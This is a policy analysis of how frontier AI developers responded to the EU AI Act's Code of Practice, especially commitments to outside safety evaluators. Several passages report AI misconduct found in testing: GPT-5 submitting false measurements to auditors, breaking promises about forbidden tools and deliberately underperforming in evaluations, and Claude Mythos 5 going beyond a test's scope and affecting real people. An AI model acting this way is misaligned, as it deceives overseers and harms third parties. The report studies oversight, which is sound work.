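OpenAI announced its decision to sign on 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the Code. It wrote in an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) that it would use the Code to demonstrate compliance and that signing reflected its commitment to "continuity, reliability, and trust" as the rules took effect. OpenAI, which had taken part in drafting the Code, said the Code reinforced measures it had pioneered, including the reports it publishes with major models and a network of outside experts who try to make its models fail.

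Anthropic followed on 21 July, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and that the Frameworks required by the Code build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. It also asked for flexibility, because the industry was still working out how to assess the risks the Code covers. It looked to "third-party organizations" like the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, for common standards.

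Neither company mentioned the requirement to use independent evaluators. Both presented the Code as an extension of what they already did, which is natural for a signatory and makes it seem that signing required little change.

These two statements don't reveal the other four companies' motives. Microsoft signed three months after asking for outside assessment to be optional. OpenAI had also resisted binding rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), it lobbied EU officials in 2023 to spare models like GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for specific uses. A year later it opposed a California bill, partly because the bill required third-party evaluations. These positions may be consistent with signing, because the Code is voluntary, has two exemptions from outside evaluation, and came with a promise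 of leniency.

### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. In a LinkedIn post quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, he wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta also complained of legal uncertainties.

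On outside evaluation, Meta had a point, since the Code normally requires outsiders to take part and Article 55 does not.

When the Commission published the Safety and Security chapter, the experts who drafted it had instead presented it as a way of complying with "one subset" of the Act's obligations. In their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they also wrote that the work had involved difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints". The Commission found the Code adequate on 1 August, after Meta had refused to sign it.

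Neither of these really answers Kaplan's objection, because a code can cover every duty in the Act and still ask for more. A better answer is that the Code binds only companies that sign it. EU sources told reporters at the time that companies could decide for themselves, according to TechInformed. Meta's objection would be stronger if the AI Office began treating the Code as the standard for everyone.

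Meta has published a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates version 1.1 to 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out. Meta had therefore probably written most of that version before seeing the Code's final text.

### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI accused the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reported, but it accepted the one chapter that requires outside evaluators. It therefore took on the same commitment to outside testing as Google or OpenAI.

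The Future of Life Institute dates xAI's Risk Management Framework to 20 August 2025, eighteen days after the duties began. The timing is consistent with xAI writing it to meet the Code's requirement that signatories have such a document, although xAI may have been planning one anyway.

No company based in China was among the first signatories, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were still not on the list in September 2026. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed safety frameworks for five American companies but none for these three. If the three Chinese companies place a model with systemic risk on the EU market, they have the same duties as Meta. Unlike Meta, they had no published framework that outsiders could use to check their conduct.

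### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements, including the Code. The Act's duties had applied for almost ten months by then, and fines could begin nine weeks later.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is, by its own description, the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the Code. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under a Californian law. OpenAI therefore has a fuller, unpublished EU document, which it owes to the AI Office as a signatory. It could have written that document and sent it to the Office long before May, so the date reveals less than it seems to.

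OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, which it introduced in 2023 and last updated in April 2025. It calls this older document the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework can go beyond the law, use its own definitions of catastrophic risk, and apply to models regardless of the computing thresholds in legislation. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal duties. Several passages closely follow the Code:

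- OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its board oversees those risks.
- Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models, with the exceptions that the Code allows.
- At least once a year it will assess the framework, and if it finds that it has not followed the Code, it will draw up a plan to put that right.
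- It will publish material changes within 30 days, with its reasons.

The document covers the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. For three of them, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability. For biological and chemical weapons, for instance, a model reaches the second tier if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and the third if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

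Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than evaluating the model before it. This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires a separate outside evaluation for each risk. If OpenAI released a new flagship model without any outside tests for manipulation, it would have to show the AI Office that one of the two exemptions applied.

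OpenAI is just as noncommittal about outside evaluators in general, writing that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" and that this "may include independent third-party evaluators". The Code is much firmer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes it as saying that signatories "must ensure" that such evaluators take part, unless an exemption applies.

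In a slightly stronger passage of the framework, OpenAI says it also considers evidence "such as" red-teaming by human experts and third-party evaluations when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. But the document doesn't commit the company to an outside test of any particular model, or to a minimum amount of time or access for the testers.

OpenAI's lawyers evidently knew the Code well. The framework cites by number the appendix on similarly safe models, which can excuse OpenAI from updating a Model Report, but not the appendix that requires outside evaluators. Legal caution is one plausible explanation, because the same text is OpenAI's framework under Californian law, and a firm promise written for the AI Office could also bind the company in the United States. The exemptions could also explain the word "may", since some models need no outside evaluation. But OpenAI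 could have promised outside tests except where the Code exempts a model.

OpenAI describes its practice in firmer terms than its obligations. It has written that, since the launch of GPT-4, it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release. OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) two days before fines became possible. In it, the company again pointed to its outside experts and its work with the American and British government institutes that test AI, but did not promise to use outside evaluators for future models.

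### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal compliance. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and issued four more versions by July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In it, the company says it will use other documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy. The main text names a Californian law but neither the AI Act nor the Code.

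The policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to cover the dangers of its models together. These reports include evaluations by outside parties "as appropriate". Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a report in only two situations. The first is when the report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, asks for a review. Anthropic says the Trust gained that power in April 2026.

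Anthropic's rules on independence are clearer than the Code's in one respect. Anthropic writes that it should not choose a team that relies wholly on AI developers like itself for income and standing. The Code does not make clear whether such a team would qualify.

But these reviewers do a different job from the Code's evaluators. They read Anthropic's report and publish comments on its reasoning, normally within 30 days, and they don't have to test a model. The reports follow their own calendar, so a review may also come after the release of a model it covers. Anthropic could therefore follow its policy fully without meeting its commitment under the Code to outside tests before release. The research organisation GovAI made a related criticism of the February version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but said that they "still largely rely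 on self-reporting".

The other document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it would use the framework to comply with California's law "and other regulatory requirements", but did not name the EU. According to the announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control. The announcement does not mention outside evaluators, though the framework itself may.

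By 23 July 2026, ten days before fines became possible, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to its description of the framework. That was the only one of the Code's four risks missing from the original announcement, so the addition suggests that Anthropic adapted either the framework or its description to the EU rules.

On the same page, Anthropic lists outside evaluations among the techniques it "may employ" and names several organisations that have tested its models. It says outside evaluators work through its programming interface, with settings that prevent Anthropic from storing their content "when eligible". This resembles the Code's rule that a developer may not store evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, but Anthropic links the practice to a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries.

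### Google DeepMind's borrowed language

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, issued version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the duties began, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Both versions state that the company will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". For a signatory, the Code is presumably one source of such requirements. The phrase would therefore be accurate whether Google had outsiders test every new flagship model or relied on the exemptions whenever it could.

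The April version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), names neither the AI Act nor the Code, but some of its wording resembles theirs. Its new glossary describes frontier models as ones that "display significant generality" and have "high-impact capabilities", both phrases from the Act. Google writes in a new governance section that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code asks signatories to "clearly define, assign and document" responsibilities for systemic risk "across all organizational levels".

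The similarities are too close to be a coincidence. Google probably revised its framework with the EU rules in mind, but it did not add the Code's rule on outside evaluators. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the update an overall improvement, but finds the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

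| Document | Date of version | Names the AI Act or the Code | Use of outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Both | "May" include them |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Neither, in its main text | Tests "as appropriate"; outside review of Risk Reports required in two situations |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Neither | "Where required or appropriate" |

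Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI are outside this comparison, and their documents may promise more or less.

### How much to read into vague wording

As with Model Reports, signatories have to publish a summary of their Framework only "if and insofar as necessary", and the full version may contain further commitments. If the published text is vague about outside evaluators or doesn't mention them, that is weak evidence that the signatory is ignoring its commitment.

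It is better evidence of how much these companies are willing to promise in public. On 18 November 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, released a clearer text that the companies could copy. This updated sample framework is in the public domain and has a separate section on independent external evaluators.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks that developers had published. They calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median. The grades cover much more than outside evaluation, but they suggest that most developers could have written considerably stronger frameworks by borrowing from each other.

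## What outside testing took place during the year

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had outsiders test new flagship models before release in the year without fines. xAI and Mistral had agreed to the Code's rule on outside evaluators, but apparently published nothing about outside tests of the flagship models they released that year. When developers disclosed how long outsiders had for testing, the period was three weeks or less. The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a suitable period.

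Most of the evidence comes from two comparisons of developers by the Future of Life Institute, published in December 2025 (with evidence up to November) and July 2026. The Institute had lobbied for compulsory outside testing, but its tables mostly repeat what developers wrote in their system cards (the reports they publish with new models) or in answers to the Institute's questionnaire. The later edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), acknowledges that the Institute cannot verify these claims and has to assume they are true.

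The Institute assesses an evaluator's independence by looking at its affiliation, its choice of methods, its freedom to use the model and its freedom to publish. It also considers how broad the tests were and how deep the access was. Expert reviewers give each company one grade for all its risk assessment, with no separate score for outside testing. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. On the reviewers' scale, a C means partial assessments with "little external input".

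### Testing that began before the duties

The December 2025 comparison includes several models released before 2 August 2025, so it can serve as a rough baseline. Google told the Institute that outside evaluators had three to five weeks to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the safety filters off. xAI reported that Grok 4's evaluators had more than five weeks and access to a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Neither company named its evaluators. The Institute found no mention of outside tests for Meta's Llama 4.

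OpenAI released GPT-5 just after the duties began. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is dated 7 August, five days into the year without fines. At least one outside evaluator had continuous access for more than two weeks before release, so that access must have begun by 24 July. Nine organisations tested the model, more than the Institute recorded for any later flagship. OpenAI had probably arranged much of this work before it saw the final Code, which came out on 10 July.

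Outside testing was therefore already normal at some of the largest developers when the duties began. The evidence about Meta's earlier use of outside testing is less reliable, because a developer can commission tests without mentioning them.

### Eight flagship releases

The table uses the Institute's records of flagship models released between August 2025 and early June 2026. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the table leaves out later models such as Claude Fable 5. Tests for deception and scheming appear under loss of control. "AISI" is the UK's AI Security Institute, and "CAISI" is its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

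| Model | Outside evaluators before release | Which of the Code's four risks they tested | Longest access | Deepest access to the model | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, Microsoft, CAISI, AISI | Biological and chemical; cyber; loss of control | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only version | Evaluators, with OpenAI's approval; OpenAI |
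| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Loss of control | Less than a week | Early version; safeguards not specified | Evaluators, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None named | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | All four | 2–3 weeks | Filters off in the evaluator's field | Google |
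| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Cyber; loss of control | Not specified | Early version with its full reasoning | Evaluators, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, AISI | Biological and chemical; cyber; loss of control | 2–3 weeks | Helpful-only version | Evaluators, with OpenAI's approval; OpenAI |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Biological; cyber; loss of control | Not specified | Helpful-only version | Meta published a summary; evaluators' rights not specified |

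A gap in the table is weak evidence of a breach, because an exemption, the August 2027 deadline or an unpublished report could explain it. It is also unclear whether Mistral Large 3 has systemic risk.

Meta's reported practice changed the most, although it had refused to sign the Code. It reported no outside tests for Llama 4, but named eight outside organisations that helped evaluate Muse Spark. Meta says four of them, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design, helped with threat modelling, experimental design, testing and interpreting results, so some of these four may have advised Meta's own testers more than they tested the model.

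xAI became less open. It had described its outside tests of Grok 4 in some detail, but the model card for Grok 4.1 did not specify any, and in 2026 xAI failed to answer the Institute's survey for the first time. Mistral did not answer either. Among these six companies, signing the Code was a poor guide to whether a developer reported outside tests. The Institute does not assess Amazon or Microsoft, the other two large signatories.

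The Chinese developers in the comparison reported very little outside testing. Z.ai said that a research academy under China's industry ministry had evaluated GLM-4.6 for general safety issues, but said it had commissioned no outside tests of the later GLM-5. The Institute found no mention of outside tests of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's flagship models in either edition.

The most common gaps concern testing time and harmful manipulation. Only four of the eight entries state how much time was allowed, which was under 20 business days in all four, and only one includes outside tests for harmful manipulation. Few entries give information about evaluators' financial ties, and only OpenAI addressed these ties for each evaluator by name.

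### How much time the evaluators had

The survey asked how long any outside evaluator had continuous access to the model before release, at most. OpenAI and Google both chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, "more than three weeks", so their longest access was about 10 to 15 business days. Their other evaluators may have had less.

This was shorter than the three to five weeks Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller update might justify less time, and Google told the Institute that it considered Gemini 3 Pro, not 3.1 Pro, its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. OpenAI gave the same answer for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.

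Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before releasing the model. This fits the very short testing period that Charnock and colleagues reported. Evaluators who already knew Anthropic's earlier models could probably make better use of that week.

The evaluators may also have tested a slightly different model from the one the public got. Google told the Institute that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that its summary model card did not mention them. Anthropic and Meta said they released the same version they tested. The Institute also printed Google's answer in OpenAI's column, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's answer is unknown.

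OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its model only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff. Meta said its outside tests came before such internal deployment. The Code ties outside evaluation to a model's release on the EU market, so OpenAI's order is compatible with it. The order matters more for loss of control than for misuse by the public, because a model that evades instructions or hides its abilities could do harm inside the company before its release.

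### Access without the safeguards

OpenAI and Meta gave evaluators helpful-only versions of their models. Google switched off the filters relevant to each evaluator's field, but reported a lower level of access than OpenAI and Meta did. Even with the filters off, a model may refuse a request because of its training, and an evaluator could mistake the refusal for a lack of ability.

The Institute's survey listed two deeper levels of access. One would let evaluators train the model further without safety checks, and the other would let them read or change its internal calculations. None of the companies that answered the question chose either. Charnock and colleagues classify querying even a helpful-only model as black-box access, the lowest level in their proposed scheme. That level seems too low for a flagship like GPT-5.5.

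Some evaluators received better information than this level implies. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI showed AISI prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. This let AISI look for weaknesses that it might have missed by sending prompts alone. Anthropic gave AISI Claude Opus 4.7's full chain of thought, which can help evaluators tell whether a model is really failing at a task or only appearing to fail.

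OpenAI, Google and Meta capped evaluators' usage, though at higher limits than ordinary customers get. Caps can matter in tests of rare behavior. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator limited to a few hundred attempts will probably never see it.

OpenAI's handling of evaluators' data is also difficult to reconcile with the Code, under which it should ask evaluators for permission to keep their data. OpenAI said it could arrange not to retain data "upon request, if technically feasible", and that this was not always possible before release. Evaluators therefore apparently have to opt out, although OpenAI may obtain their permission in its contracts. Google said it neither logs nor retains evaluators' inputs and outputs, although some evaluators agree to share them.

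### Which risks outsiders tested

Only Google reported outside tests for all four of the Code's risks. Its outside evaluators for harmful manipulation looked at radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy. Google also ran its own study in which people talked with a model that tried to change their beliefs.

Anthropic ran its own manipulation tests on Claude Opus 4.7, using invented campaigns to suppress votes and polarise a country. It concluded that the model would still need substantial human direction for most steps of such a campaign. The Institute recorded no outside evaluator for these tests. The Institute also found no mention of manipulation tests on GPT-5.5, by either OpenAI or outsiders. This fits the exploratory approach to manipulation in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

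The Institute recorded no outside evaluator for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for either of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7, though Anthropic ran biological tests itself. OpenAI had more outside help with these risks than any other developer, and its system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on biological evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI. But OpenAI's outside tests covered biology and chemistry, with no mention of radiological or nuclear weapons.

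Based on public information, no Anthropic or OpenAI flagship model in the table met the Code's risk-by-risk standard without relying on an exemption. Google came closest, but it published too little about each of its three evaluators' work for readers to judge whether all four sets of tests were adequate.

### How independent the evaluators were

In its answers to the Institute, OpenAI listed CAISI, AISI, METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio as having no governance ties to the company. It also listed CAISI, AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it, but the other three are not on those two lists.

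OpenAI may have left them out only because it pays them, which the Code probably allows. But the Code rules out financial dependence, and OpenAI did not state that these three were free of it. The omission would matter most for loss of control, because Apollo Research was the only organisation that directly tested GPT-5.5 for scheming and strategic deception. If Apollo did not qualify as independent, OpenAI would have had no independent test for that risk.

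Such dependence is less likely when evaluators work with more than one developer. Apollo tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so it could probably survive losing one of them as a client. Irregular and SecureBio each worked on models from OpenAI and Meta.

Two evaluators had closer ties to the developers whose models they tested. Microsoft, whose security team tested GPT-5, is a major investor in OpenAI. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, before Scale tested Muse Spark's resistance to harmful requests. The Code requires an evaluator to be independent of both a signatory and its associates, so neither Microsoft nor Scale would be a safe choice for meeting the requirement. However, OpenAI had eight other evaluators for GPT-5, and Meta has not signed the Code.

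Google said it checks every outside tester's independence, including governance and commercial dependence, and that its payments do not depend on the testers' conclusions. It did not publish the results of those checks. The Institute found no specific information about financial ties between Anthropic or Meta and their evaluators, though AISI, the only evaluator named for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, is a government body.

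Some evaluators also work for the regulator. FAR.AI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and from February 2026 it led the AI Office's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with SecureBio as a partner. The Office presumably chose them partly for their experience with real models. That experience also means the Office might one day need their advice on a developer that pays them, or on tests they ran themselves.

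### What the evaluators could publish

Apollo Research published its own account of its work on GPT-5, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, which reported that the model deceived people less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but still did so. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5 submitted false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory trouble, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately underperformed in evaluations so that it would not lose capabilities. Once Apollo had published these findings, OpenAI would have found it awkward to leave them out of its own account.

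Evaluators can publish freely about OpenAI's models if they test the released version. If they test a model before release, a confidentiality agreement requires them to get OpenAI's approval to publish. METR, AISI and SecureBio have published results from tests before release, and METR stated that OpenAI's review had not led it to change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards. It said that some evaluators, including the government institutes, prefer to keep some of their full findings private.

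Google's terms seem to have been the most restrictive among the companies that answered. It selected only one of the survey's publication arrangements, in which the company summarises the evaluators' main findings, and Google decides what the summary contains. The public therefore got the least independent evidence of what Google's testers found, although Google had the broadest outside testing of the four risks.

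On 4 August 2026, two days after the year ended, AISI published its own account of tests in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The deep access helped AISI discover the behavior but also made the test dangerous. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

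### Who paid for the testing

The best public evidence on spending shows who pays, but not how much. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. It also gives them free access to its models, which it does not consider a financial incentive because they use that access mainly for the evaluations. Google pays evaluators for their time. Neither company told the Institute what this cost.

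The number of evaluators is a poor guide to how much was spent on testing. Seven organisations tested GPT-5.5, each with access for no more than three weeks, which makes at most 21 organisation-weeks. That would be up to 42 person-weeks if each organisation assigned two people full time, or up to 210 if each assigned ten. Any cost estimate would therefore depend mostly on the assumed staffing.

Outside testing can also increase without the developer spending more, because governments and donors pay for some of it. British taxpayers fund AISI, the only outside evaluator named for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had to provide the model and some staff time, but the named outside tests may have cost it little else. By contrast, most of the eight organisations Meta used for Muse Spark were companies that normally charge for their work, so Meta probably spent more on outside testing than it had for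 Llama 4.

OpenAI's use of outside evaluators does not seem to have grown rapidly. The company named nine organisations for GPT-5 and seven for GPT-5.5, although it also started a longer collaboration with METR on loss of control and on AI systems that do AI research. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked capacity. Such shortages limit how much even wealthy developers can spend on outside evaluation, and they make the Code's exemption for developers who cannot find an evaluator more relevant.

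Several developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find flaws, and some publish the amounts. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (a single method of getting past the safeguards) that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of its biological test questions. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. These sums are small for companies of this size, and they fund the search for one kind of weakness. The Code treats bug bounties as a way to monitor a model after release, so they do not replace outside evaluation before release.

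In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind OpenAI, committed a much larger sum. It said it would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as one core area. OpenAI said this area includes support for independent testing, but gave no breakdown. The money could ease the shortage of evaluators, but an organisation that relied on the Foundation for most of its income might no longer count as independent when it tested OpenAI's models.

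### METR's reviews of risk reports

Tests can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but someone still has to decide whether the results and the safeguards together justify releasing it. Developers increasingly put their case for release in writing, and METR began reviewing these written arguments during the year.

The first review came in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

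In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks from AI that automates research. In both cases, METR published a second review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Outside review therefore seems to have influenced what Anthropic wrote, although both reviews came after the release of Opus 4.6.

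For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR also assessed whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies took part voluntarily. The assessment was not tied to any model's release, so it would not by itself satisfy the Code's rule on testing before release.

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 tables understate this work. The Institute recorded no independent review of internal safety evaluations for any of the nine companies, but it looked only at their current flagship models. Anthropic's was Opus 4.7, so the tables left out METR's reviews of earlier Anthropic models.

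METR's most critical review appeared on 20 October 2026, after the year without fines, but it concerned Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

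The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. A right of veto still makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers cannot know whether a company has blocked others.

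Anthropic announced broader terms five days before that review came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

The first results came on 5 November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had seen a private version of the August risk report and extensive other data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

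This time Anthropic used its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where important evidence was missing. In October, METR had access to only one document and published its review without redactions. In November it knew far more about Anthropic's work, but readers could check less of its reasoning.

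## How much of the outside testing the EU rules explain

Several large developers used outside evaluators during the year without fines. They might have commissioned the same tests if the EU had set no dates.

No controlled comparison can show how much of the outside testing the EU rules explain. The duties began on the same day for every provider of a new model, and a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so there is rarely a separate American version, tested without regard to EU law, to compare with a European one. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thought companies were unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions to avoid the AI Act, because training costs so much. The next best method is to work out what each possible cause would have led developers to do, and compare that with what they did.

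### Other reasons to use outside evaluators

Leading developers made voluntary safety promises at government summits in Bletchley in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. In a February progress report, OpenAI (2025) presented its work with METR and Apollo Research as part of keeping those promises. Meta's first safety framework also stems from the Seoul summit. According to the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, Meta committed there to identify thresholds for "intolerable risk" and be open about them.

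Government institutes were also testing models. Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with the American institute, now called CAISI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology. That December, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* described work with the American and British institutes as part of the company's existing process. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers may therefore have had more outside testing than they published.

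California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, five months into the year without fines. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, a developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it engages with third parties. The state can fine the developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that asks for more detail, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois enacted the law in July 2026, too late to explain much of the year's testing.

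Customers, investors and insurers can also push developers toward outside testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. A business that bears this risk itself has a financial reason to prefer a model that outsiders have checked. But the researchers doubt that market pressure is enough, because some developers don't depend on business customers and others could gain for a while by cutting corners.

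The models' capabilities gave developers another reason to use outside testers. Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, that the model would probably count as "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards. A developer with that result has good reason to want a second opinion, whatever the law requires. The incidents of 2026 affected both how much outsiders test and how they do it. In one case, the testing company Irregular meant to isolate its cybersecurity exercises from the internet, but a configuration error let the models reach it. OpenAI responded by working to make outsiders' test environments more secure.

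| Possible cause | When | What it would lead one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises at Bletchley and Seoul | November 2023, May 2024 | Outside tests before August 2025, including at companies that later refused the Code | OpenAI, Google and xAI reported such tests; Meta reported none for Llama 4 |
| Government testing agreements | August 2024, May 2026 | Tests for weapons and cyber risks, many of them unpublished | The institutes tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic; less is public about the other companies |
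| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | More public documents, with no push towards manipulation tests | OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote documents for the law |
| New York and Illinois laws | January 2027 | Preparations in late 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Customers, investors, insurers | No fixed date | Most testing where business customers matter most | Poor fit for Meta, which tested a consumer product widely, and for Mistral, which sells to businesses and reported no tests |
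| More capable models and incidents | Mainly from spring 2026 | More tests for cyber risks and loss of control | Meta reported both; Anthropic gave METR deeper access in October |
| EU rules | First draft of the Code November 2024, duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Outside tests of all four of the Code's risks, lasting about 20 business days | Only Google reported all four; no developer disclosed 20 days for a flagship released that year |

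### Testing before and after the EU dates

If the EU duties had caused a large increase in outside testing, it should have come soon after August 2025. At OpenAI, most of the growth came earlier. Outsiders tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a voluntary G7 scheme, OpenAI reported that METR and Apollo Research had tested o1, a model from late 2024. In July 2025 a developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs had tested its model before release, and that it had paid some private consultants. After August, the number of organisations OpenAI named as testers of a flagship model fell from nine to seven, and Google's evaluators got less time.

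Meta's outside testing grew between the releases of Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later. The EU duties and California's law both took effect during that year. Muse Spark also came from a new laboratory at Meta, whose managers may simply have wanted more outside help.

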